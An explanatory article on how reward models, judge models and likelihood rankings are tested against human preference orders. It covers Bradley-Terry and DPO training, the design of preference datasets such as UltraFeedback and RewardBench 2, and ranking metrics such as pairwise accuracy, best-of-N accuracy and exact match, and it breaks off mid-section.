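# Measuring how well models rank several completions against human preferences

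## What is being ranked, and by what?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, it writes a completion. If it runs several times on the same prompt, it will usually write different completions, some better than others. Ranking tests measure whether a model can tell which are better. A dataset supplies the prompt, two or more completions and a judgement of their quality. The order given by that judgement is called the gold order, and the model under test has to reproduce it. Anything that produces an order to compare with the gold order is called a scorer.

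Scorers matter because developers use them to build other models. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) says their main uses are to provide the training signal for a chat model, filter its training data, or pick the best of several candidate answers while the model is in use. In each case, the scorer's ranking mistakes carry over into the finished product.

### One prompt, four completions

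Suppose a user asks: "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" A dataset holds four completions, best first:

- **A:** "About six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water to stop the cooking."
- **B:** "Six minutes."
- **C:** "It depends on how you like your eggs."
- **D:** "Twelve minutes."

Completion A is right and adds a useful step. B is right but gives no extra detail, C doesn't answer the question, and D is wrong because twelve minutes gives a hard yolk. The gold order is therefore A, B, C, D. The test treats this order as correct, though someone in a hurry might well put B first. Many datasets have less than a full ranking, such as only a best answer and some worse ones. Four completions make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD.

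### Three kinds of scorer

A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a small added layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. The model reads the prompt with one completion at a time, so it never compares completions directly. Sorting the scores gives the ranking. For the egg question, a reward model might give A a score of 2.0, B 1.0, C 0.5 and D −0.5, which matches the gold order.

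A judge is a general language model given written instructions to assess completions. Under a well-known prompt reproduced by Lambert, the judge must compare two answers, explain itself briefly, then choose one or declare a tie. It must also ignore the answers' position and length. Malik and colleagues tried two methods for judging four completions, having the judge either pick the best or rate each one separately, and reported whichever worked better for each model. The choice of method affects what can be measured, because picking the best leaves the other three unranked, while ratings order all four but can produce ties.

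The third kind of scorer is an ordinary language model, with no extra layer and no instructions to judge. Such a model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole completion $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

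If a completion has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.02. For long texts these products become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms instead: −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91. Sorting completions by this sum gives a likelihood ranking. This method works for any model whose token probabilities researchers can access.

A completion's probability is not a measure of its quality, and it falls as the completion gets longer. Suppose completion A has 20 tokens with a typical probability of 0.6 each, and B has three tokens at 0.5 each. The model predicts A better token by token, but A's total probability is about 0.00004 and B's is 0.125. B is more than three thousand times as probable, mostly because it is short. Averaging over tokens (length normalisation) removes this effect, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms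 Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that nobody knows how to sample text from the averaged probabilities, so a ranking based on them may mean little for what the model writes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference data mostly contain comparisons ("A is better than B"), whereas a reward model has to output numbers. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. With each strength written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's score, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

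$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B differ by 1, and σ(1) is 0.73. The model therefore predicts that 73% of raters, or one rater 73% of the time, will prefer A. The difference between A and D is 2.5, which raises the prediction to 92%.

Developers train a reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, they minimise −log σ(r of the better completion − r of the worse one), where r is the reward model's score. If A is the better completion, the loss is 0.31 when the model scores A higher than B by 1, and 1.31 when it scores B higher by 1.

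The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to all four scores for the egg question would change no prediction and no loss, so the training data do not fix the level of the scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had to set it by hand, shifting their reward model so that answers written by people scored zero on average. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state that two sets of scores imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 1.0 on an egg question and 3.0 on a tax question are therefore no evidence that the tax answer is better, because scores can be compared only within a prompt.

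The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea from pairs to whole orders. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on, with each item's chance equal to its share of the strength still on the table. For the example scores, A comes first with probability 0.60, B then leads the remaining three with probability 0.55, and C beats D with probability 0.73. Multiplied together, these give about 0.24. A rater whose tastes followed the scores exactly would produce the order A, B, C, D only about one time in four, even though the same rater would prefer A to D more than nine times in ten. (A random order would match it one time in 24.)

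### How preference training works

Developers collect preference data mainly to train chat models, and the training explains where reward models and reference models come from.

Training starts with a model that has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example prompts with good answers. Ouyang and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, and contractors wrote the answers.

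Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adds comparisons. The OpenAI team asked contractors to rank between four and nine completions of a prompt, and trained a reward model on all the pairs in each ranking. The team then trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

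A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a language model that chases the score without limit can drift towards answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and penalise distance from it. The goal of the training is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

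where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far their probabilities differ on the text that the model in training writes. The constant β sets the price of moving away: a large β keeps the model close to its starting point and a small β lets it roam.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result, that the model which best meets the RLHF goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turning that relation around expresses the score through the two models' probabilities:

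$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the log-probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model give a completion. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible completion, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing beyond the preference pairs and two language models:

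$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the better completion of the pair and $y_l$ the worse. Training minimises the average over the dataset. Each $\hat r$ term, known as an implicit reward, is β times the change that training has made to a completion's log-probability.

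In the egg example, the token probabilities above give A a log-probability of −10.2 under the reference model and B one of −2.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises A to −7.2 and lowers B to −4.1. A has gained 3 and B has lost 2, so the gap between their changes is 5. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The fine-tuned model still gives B about 22 times the probability of A, because the loss rewards movement away from the reference model, not the final order of the probabilities. With a larger β, smaller changes express the same preference. A 73% preference for A requires a gap of 10 when β is 0.1 but only 2 when β is 0.5.

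*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, storing them and freeing the memory the model uses, since the model never changes. It also describes a known side effect of DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two completions, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the worse one falls further.

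Lambert describes preference training in 2026 as one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the comparisons Lambert reviews, reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO, but DPO is still widely used because it is much simpler to run.

### Old text and new text

A ranking test uses completions that already exist, so the model under test writes at most a verdict. This is the natural test for a reward model, which cannot write answers. It is less obviously suited to a chat model, because users see what the model writes, not how it would rank other people's text.

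The usual measure of that is the win rate, which is how often people or a judge model prefer a model's newly written answers to a rival's answers to the same prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of their largest RLHF model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without the extra training, 85% of the time. A win rate needs fresh judgements for every new model, and it depends on the opponent and the judge. Rafailov and colleagues found that the choice of judge mattered when they compared summaries from DPO and PPO. Human raters chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise, so the wording of the prompt changed which method won.

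Ranking tests need no fresh judgements, because one set of gold orders works for every scorer, but they don't measure the quality of what a model writes. A model may rank A above D and still write something like C when a user asks the question. Chen and colleagues, who measured how well many chat models rank existing completions, do not recommend the result as a measure of a model's quality. They use it to study what preference training does.

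Even within ranking tests, the result depends on how one counts agreement with the gold order. Suppose one scorer orders the egg completions B, A, C, D and another orders them A, D, C, B. Counted by pairs, the first scorer gets five of six right and the second gets three, which is no better than chance. If only the top choice counts, the second scorer is right and the first is wrong. If the whole order has to match, both are wrong.

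Published benchmarks differ in how many completions a model must compare. In the first version of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the model picks the better of two completions, so guessing scores 50%. In the second version, it picks the best of four for most questions, where guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on the second version on average. They also made the questions harder, so the headline scores alone don't show how much of the drop comes from the extra completions.

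## How do preference datasets record judgements over several completions?

A preference dataset can test a scorer only on the parts of a ranking that it records. If it records only the best of four completions, it can show whether the scorer picks that one, but it has no reference order for the other three. Dataset builders collect partial rankings mainly because reading and comparing long texts takes time.

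### Choosing one

The simplest record is a single choice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed workers hired through the labelling company Scale AI the start of a text and four continuations, and asked them to pick the best. Workers have to read the prompt regardless of the number of options, so offering four spreads that effort over more continuations. The researchers had also tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. They collected 5,000 choices for tasks about writing style and 60,000 for summarisation, and released some of them.

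For the egg question, such a record would contain the letter A. It settles three of the six pairs (AB, AC and AD) and leaves BC, BD and CD open. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on the choice itself, by making this probability as high as possible:

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

This is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, which gave 0.60 for the example scores.

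*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a much larger dataset in the same format. Its 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 choices among four completions. Two thirds of the choices concern conversations in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of them in their own words. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same completions, so researchers can see how opinion divided. The vast majority of preference datasets did not allow this when Chen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, because they had one rater per item or published only the combined verdict.

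With two completions, one choice gives the whole order. In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two of its replies at every turn. They picked the more helpful reply in one half of the project, but in the other half they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so those choices have to be reversed to get a gold order. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt.

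Pairs remain common in new datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains human judgements on 40,476 pairs, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages besides English. More than 6,400 people took part, and the science and code questions went to people with relevant degrees or work experience. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one completion to "much better" for the other. The dataset records more about each pair than Community Alignment does, including how strong the preference is, but it has no judgements of how a third or fourth completion would compare.

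### Ranking several

For OpenAI's InstructGPT model, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine completions at a time, producing the fullest record of any team discussed here. Their rankings covered about 33,000 training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues chose long rankings to collect comparisons faster. OpenAI did not release the rankings, so outside researchers have had to find full rankings elsewhere.

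*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, a public dataset built with more than 13,500 volunteers. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote the prompts and replies, except for about 5% of the messages, which are synthetic. Several people could reply to the same message, so each conversation is a branching tree, and other volunteers ranked the competing replies by dragging them into order. Their instructions were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. The published data give each reply's rank after a voting method has merged the volunteers' rankings.

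OpenAssistant contains fewer long rankings than this description suggests. The team changed its collection settings over time, and the settings printed in the paper allow at most two replies to a message, so a ranking collected under them compares only two replies. Testing scorers on longer rankings requires first selecting the messages with three or more ranked replies.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, ordered five completions per prompt without asking anyone to compare all five at once. Their Chinese-language test, CheemsBench, has 2,492 prompts. For each prompt, annotators did five tasks, comparing three neighbouring completions in each. If the completions are arranged in a circle, the tasks cover 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5, 4-5-1 and 5-1-2, so all ten pairs are compared, neighbours twice and the others once.

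In CheemsBench, different people compared different completions of the same prompt, so their judgements could conflict. One person might put completion 1 above 2, another 2 above 3, and a third 3 above 1. An algorithm then puts the conflicting completions into one group with no order inside it. The result is a partial ranking, in which some pairs have a gold order and others have none. Full rankings of five completions for each of the 2,492 prompts would yield 24,920 pairs, and CheemsBench has 17,600 (71%).

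### Rating each completion

A rater can give each completion a mark instead of comparing completions, and sorting the marks produces an order. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known dataset of this kind. It has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 gave each completion a mark from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria (following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), with written reasons. It saw all four completions together, which the team hoped would keep its standards consistent.

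Averaging the four marks gives each completion one score. Ties are common on such a coarse scale, and tied completions have no order. Six pairs per prompt would make 383,802 pairs, but the published count is 340,025. Ties probably explain most of the missing 11%.

The dataset also contains a second set of marks, from a separate step in which GPT-4 criticised each completion alone and gave it an overall score. The two sets can rank the same four completions differently, so a result on UltraFeedback is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which marks they used. Cui and colleagues preferred the averages to the overall scores.

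Ratings can disagree with direct comparisons even when the same people make both. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same pairs of completions. Annotators first rated each completion on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call the two equal.

Ratings and direct comparisons can disagree. An annotator may well give completions A and B from the egg example the same helpfulness rating, since both state the right time, but choose A over B for its advice about cold water. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent preference. In 7.4% of cases, the ratings differed by a point or more but the annotators' choices averaged out to no preference.

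Individual ratings and direct comparisons agree well when one completion is clearly better, and their correlation across the dataset is 0.90. They disagree mostly on close pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that people who rate completions one at a time use a different standard from people who compare them. In their early experiments, preferences derived from ratings also produced worse Bradley-Terry reward models. The team published 7,118 comparisons after removing pairs on which annotators differed widely or had no clear preference overall.

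### Votes and known answers

Some datasets use judgements that people made for other reasons. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) takes posts from online forums and treats the comments under each post as its completions. Votes determine their order, but an older comment has had more time to collect votes. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), SHP therefore counts one comment as better than another only if it has more votes and has not been visible for longer.

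Suppose a comment posted at noon has 40 votes and one posted at nine that morning has 15. The noon comment got more votes in less time, so the pair enters the dataset. If the votes were reversed, the nine o'clock comment might be ahead only because it had three more hours to collect votes, so the pair would be left out. A post with many comments therefore yields a partial ranking, in which some pairs have no recorded order.

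Even a valid pair may be based on only a few votes. Cui and colleagues kept only SHP pairs in which one comment's score was more than twice the other's, and at most five pairs per post. This left 198,556 pairs. Stack Exchange Preference is a similar dataset drawn from question-and-answer sites and used for software engineering.

RewardBench 2 relies on correctness rather than taste. Each of its 1,865 prompts comes with one acceptable completion and three unacceptable ones, except for 102 questions with several right answers. Like a choice of the best among four, this gives the order of three of the six pairs of completions. The other three pairs have no order because the wrong completions were never meant to be ranked, whereas Ziegler's workers may well have had a second favourite that nobody asked about.

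Malik and colleagues established correctness differently for each type of question. Short programs checked whether a completion obeyed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. For mathematics, the team took the most common answer among many attempts as a first guess and checked every item by hand. Two language models had to agree before a completion counted as factually accurate or inaccurate, and GPT-4o applied written rules to decide which completions complied with a harmful request. For the questions about staying on topic, the team produced the bad completions by altering the prompt, and checked the method but not each completion.

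The table compares the datasets. "Choices" are selections of the best among four.

| Dataset | Completions per prompt | Who wrote them | Who or what ordered them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | One language model at a time, or two versions of it | Hired workers chose the best | 5,000 choices (style), 60,000 (summaries) |
| Community Alignment | 4 | Language models, mostly prompted for variety | Paid annotators chose the best | 233,319 choices |
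| HH-RLHF | 2 | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | 169,352 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 17 models | 3–5 annotators per pair | 40,476 pairs |
| InstructGPT | 4–9 | OpenAI's models | Contractors ranked all | 33,000 prompts |
| OpenAssistant | 2 or more | Volunteers | Volunteers ranked all | 10,968 complete conversation trees |
| CheemsBench | 5 | Various models | Annotators, three at a time | 17,600 pairs |
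| UltraFeedback | 4 | 17 models | GPT-4's ratings | 340,025 pairs |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2 | Various models | Annotators rated and compared | 7,118 pairs |
| SHP | Varies | Forum users | Votes and posting times | 198,556 pairs after filtering |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 in most cases | 20 models and some people | Programs, models and manual checks | 1,865 prompts |

### Labels from people and labels from models

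UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so a scorer that puts 80% of the dataset's pairs in the labelled order agrees with GPT-4 on 80% of them. Its agreement with people could be higher or lower.

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with students' on 400 pairs, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three other test sets. Three students judged each pair and could declare a tie, so random answers would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and any two students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 agrees with a student about as often as another student does. It matched the majority of the three in 68.6% of pairs, so using the majority's judgement instead would change nearly a third of its labels.

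GPT-4 and the students disagreed most on reasoning questions. The team asked an expert to work out which answers to these questions were correct, and the results were close to the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had judged the team's own model too harshly, so some of the disagreement on these questions came from GPT-4's errors rather than a difference of taste.

GPT-4's ratings may also be biased, since Wang and colleagues note in their survey of earlier datasets that it tends to prefer its own writing and that of models trained to write like it. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models in the UltraFeedback pool, and OpenAI's models scored highest on all four qualities. They were among the strongest models of 2023 and may well have deserved those scores, but we can't tell from the ratings how much of their lead was due to favouritism.

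CheemsPreference, a training set that Wen and colleagues built alongside their test, has both human and GPT-4o labels, which allows a rare comparison. People judged completions for 3,260 prompts and GPT-4o judged them for 27,861. The better completions average 440 characters and the worse ones 433 in the part that people judged, compared with 458 and 394 in GPT-4o's part. The prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but the larger gap in GPT-4o's part fits a known bias of model judges towards longer text. The team used a reward model trained on the human labels to filter out inconsistent GPT-4o labels, and discarded some pairs to balance the lengths.

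Among other widely used datasets, Wang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and the HelpSteer series as human-labelled and Nectar as labelled by GPT-4. Skywork-Preference combines existing datasets of both kinds, so a single score on it mixes agreement with people and with models.

### Turning an order into pairs

Reward models usually train on pairs, and many tests count pairs, so researchers convert longer records. In a ranking of K completions, each one can be paired with K − 1 others. Adding these up counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

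$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Four completions give six pairs, five give ten and nine give 36. The 33,000 InstructGPT prompts must therefore have yielded at least 198,000 pairs, and would have yielded nearly 1.2 million if every ranking had covered nine completions.

The pairs taken from a ranking contain less information than the same number of independent judgements. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, so the third pair adds nothing. Four completions give six pairs, and six independent yes-or-no answers could come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 possible orders. For nine completions, 36 independent answers could come out in about 69 billion ways, but there are only 362,880 orders. One mistake can also affect several pairs, since a rater who overlooks an error in one of four completions may get all three of its pairs wrong.

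Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled all the pairs together for training. Each completion came up in as many as eight separate updates of the reward model, and the model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples at the expense of general patterns. The team then trained on all the pairs from each prompt together and divided their total loss by the number of pairs. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model had to process each completion only once.

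The same caution applies to testing. A test with 500 prompts and four ranked completions per prompt has 3,000 pairs, but these are much weaker evidence than 3,000 pairs from separate prompts. Error margins calculated as if every pair were independent are too narrow. A plain count of pairs also gives more weight to prompts with more completions, so one ranking of nine completions counts as much as six rankings of four.

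Dataset sizes also need careful reading, because papers count comparisons differently. In CheemsBench, a comparison is one pair of completions. Ziegler and colleagues count one choice among four completions as a comparison, which yields three pairs because the chosen completion is preferred to each of the others. The figures for Community Alignment appear to follow the same usage. If so, its 233,319 comparisons would amount to about 700,000 pairs.

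Researchers often do the reverse, cutting a record of several completions down to one pair. DPO needs one better and one worse completion, so the developers of the chat model Zephyr made a two-completion version of UltraFeedback. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the chosen completion is the one GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected one is drawn at random from the other three. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that this version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

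For the egg question, the rule would keep one of AB, AC or AD and discard the other five pairs. BC, BD and CD could never appear, so the reduced data contain no examples of a mediocre completion beating a bad one. The size of the gap between the paired completions also depends on chance, because A may be paired with the next-best completion or the worst.

This can reverse a comparison between two scorers. In the earlier example, the scorer with the order B, A, C, D got five of the six pairs right, and the scorer with the order A, D, C, B got three. Suppose a test has many prompts like this one, and the Zephyr rule reduces each to a single pair. The first scorer is wrong whenever the draw picks B, so it gets 67% right. The second scorer always ranks A first, so it gets 100%, although it ranks the wrong answer D above the correct answer B.

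### Choosing the completions

The choice of completions can make a test easy or hard even before anyone decides how to count. Suppose a single rater labels each pair, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with the egg scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The rater picks the completion with the higher score 92% of the time for pairs like A and D, but only 62% of the time for pairs like B and C. A scorer that knew the scores exactly would therefore get 92% on a test made of the first kind of pair and 62% on a test made of the second, and no scorer could be expected to do better on either.

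Completions from the same model tend to be close in quality. Ziegler and colleagues took most of their sets of four completions from a single model, and even the researchers agreed on the best one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. UltraFeedback drew its completions from models ranging from small open ones such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, so many of its sets contain one that is clearly worse than the rest.

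HelpSteer3-Preference shows that prompts may matter too. Annotators mostly reported clear preferences on the general, science and code questions, but verdicts on the multilingual questions cluster around "no difference". Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from early ChatGPT users, were simpler, so the competing models did about equally well. They also mention that a different company supplied the annotators for the other questions and may have trained them to give stronger verdicts.

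When completions differ widely in quality, a scorer may also learn to recognise the better model's style without assessing what it wrote. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by including several sizes of the same model family, so that text in a similar style would vary in quality. The first RewardBench had a cruder flaw of this type, because a scorer could get its mathematics pairs right from the formatting alone. Wang and colleagues report that the correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it under a heading.

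The selection of completions also limits which preferences a dataset can record. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four completions are secular, the dataset can't record the first group's preference, however many people the researchers ask.

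The team tested 21 models on everyday prompts and sorted the completions by the values they expressed. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four completions leaned towards traditional values, or none put economic and physical security first. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method for most of its completions.

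The researchers then tested how the narrow sets affected training. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset with completions from 21 models, and had a judge model pick the completion in each pair that better fitted a given set of values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original completions beat their untuned versions on those values only about as often as expected by chance. With the same prompts and judge but completions written for variety, win rates rose to around 70% to 90%.

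## What do pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and exact match each measure?

Pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and exact match are always equal when a prompt has two completions, because ranking the only pair correctly also means picking the best completion and getting the whole order right. With three or more completions, they can differ.

In the formulas below, $M$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of completions for a prompt, and $s(y)$ is the score given to completion $y$. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The examples leave out ties, which need separate rules.

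### Correct pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the gold order:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[s(y_w^i) > s(y_l^i)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the test, $y_w$ is the better completion in a pair and $y_l$ is the worse one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) applies this to prompts with five completions, which give ten pairs per prompt.

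Pairwise accuracy weights every pair equally. In the egg example, swapping the two correct answers, A and B, gets one pair wrong, and so does swapping the two useless ones, C and D. The size of the gap between scores doesn't affect any of the measures in this comparison, because they all use only the order. A scorer gets the same credit for putting A ahead of B by 0.001 as by 5.

Statisticians often report the same count as Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. It is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, every pair is either correct or wrong, so

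$$\tau = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{K(K-1)/2} = 2P - 1$$

Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so five correct pairs out of six give a tau of 0.67, and three out of six give 0. Tau therefore adds no information to pairwise accuracy, but the formula is useful for checking published tables. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports both numbers on a video benchmark with four completions per item. The scorer MM-RLHF-Reward gets 67.0% of pairs right, which implies a tau of 0.34, close to the 0.352 in the table. R1-Reward gets 68.4%, which implies 0.37, but the table lists 0.496. Ties could explain the difference if they made up about 13% of R1-Reward's pairs and counted as errors in the accuracy but as neither right nor wrong in tau.

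Spearman's correlation, the main ranking measure in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), does contain something new. It depends on how far each completion has moved:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a completion's gold rank and its rank in the scorer's order. Because of the squares, one long move costs more than several short ones. The orders A, D, C, B and B, C, D, A both have three correct pairs and a tau of 0. Their Spearman correlations are 0.2 and −0.2, because B, C, D, A drops the best completion from first place to last.

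### The best completion

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the scorer puts the gold best completion above all the others. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, write it as a product:

$$B = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{L_i} g\big(y_i^{\text{winner}},\, y_{ij}^{\text{loser}}\big)$$

$L_i$ is the number of losing completions for prompt $i$, and $g$ is 1 if the scorer prefers the winner to a given loser and 0 otherwise. The product of the $g$ values is therefore 1 only if the scorer prefers the winner to every loser. If A is the winner and the scorer ranks the completions B, A, C, D, the factors are 0, 1 and 1, and the prompt scores 0.

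The values of $g$ can come from a reward model's scores or from a judge that compares two completions at a time. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses such a judge on RewardBench 2, comparing the good completion with each bad one twice, once in each order. The prompt counts as a win only if the good completion beats every bad one.

The winner in RMB is not always the best completion available. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 score the completions, and any completion that scored higher than at least two others could be a winner. The egg question could yield one list where A must beat B, C and D, and another where B must beat C and D. A model that ranks them B, A, C, D would fail the first list and pass the second. A shorter list is also easier to pass by luck, since a random order puts the winner first one time in three when there are two losers and one time in four when there are three.

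Best-of-N accuracy uses only the pairs that contain the best completion, which is three of six pairs for four completions and six of 21 for seven. A scorer that always found the best of seven completions but reversed the order of the other six would get 100% on best-of-N accuracy and 29% on pairwise accuracy, well below chance. Best-of-N accuracy also doesn't show how badly a scorer missed, because a prompt scores 0 whether the scorer ranked the best completion second or last.

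### The whole order

Exact match is the share of prompts on which the scorer's whole order equals the gold order. Chen and colleagues define it as

$$E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\nu_i = \rho_i\big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the gold order and $\nu_i$ the scorer's, in their case a likelihood ranking. They call this "ranking accuracy", and use the same name for pairwise accuracy on datasets with two completions per prompt. Two results under that name can therefore have very different chance levels, 50% for a dataset of pairs and 4.2% for one with four completions. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, apply the same rule to sets of three and four research reports written by AI systems, and call it full ranking consistency.

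This definition needs a complete gold order, which CheemsBench doesn't always have, because its annotators' conflicting judgements leave some completions unordered. Wen and colleagues instead require every recorded pair to be correct:

$$E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{all recorded pairs of prompt } j \text{ are correct}\big]$$

The two definitions agree on a complete ranking, since only the gold order gets every pair right. This formula gives best-of-N accuracy if the record contains only a winner and its losers, and pairwise accuracy if it contains a single pair.

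Exact match in this form gets easier as the annotators leave more of the order undecided. Suppose they agree on which of five completions ranks fourth and which ranks fifth, but contradict each other on the top three. The top three can then come in any order, so six of the 120 possible orders pass. A random order passes 5% of the time, compared with 0.8% when the annotators agree on the complete ranking.

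Exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct ranking. If the human ranking is A, B, C, D, then A, B, D, C and the fully reversed order both score 0. *Non-Autoregressive Sentence Ordering* (2023), which is about putting shuffled sentences back in order, calls exact match the most rigid of the existing measures.

Researchers can also compare whole orders without knowing the right one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has each scorer rank the same four completions under three paraphrases of a prompt, and counts how often all three orders are identical. Random orders would all match on average once in 576 prompts. A scorer can produce identical orders every time and still be wrong, for instance by always ranking longer completions higher.

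### Position by position

A softer alternative is to count the completions that land in exactly the right place. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, define such a measure for Long-RewardBench, a test with very long prompts, and call it the Rank Match Ratio:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the scorer and the gold order have the same completion in place } k\big]$$

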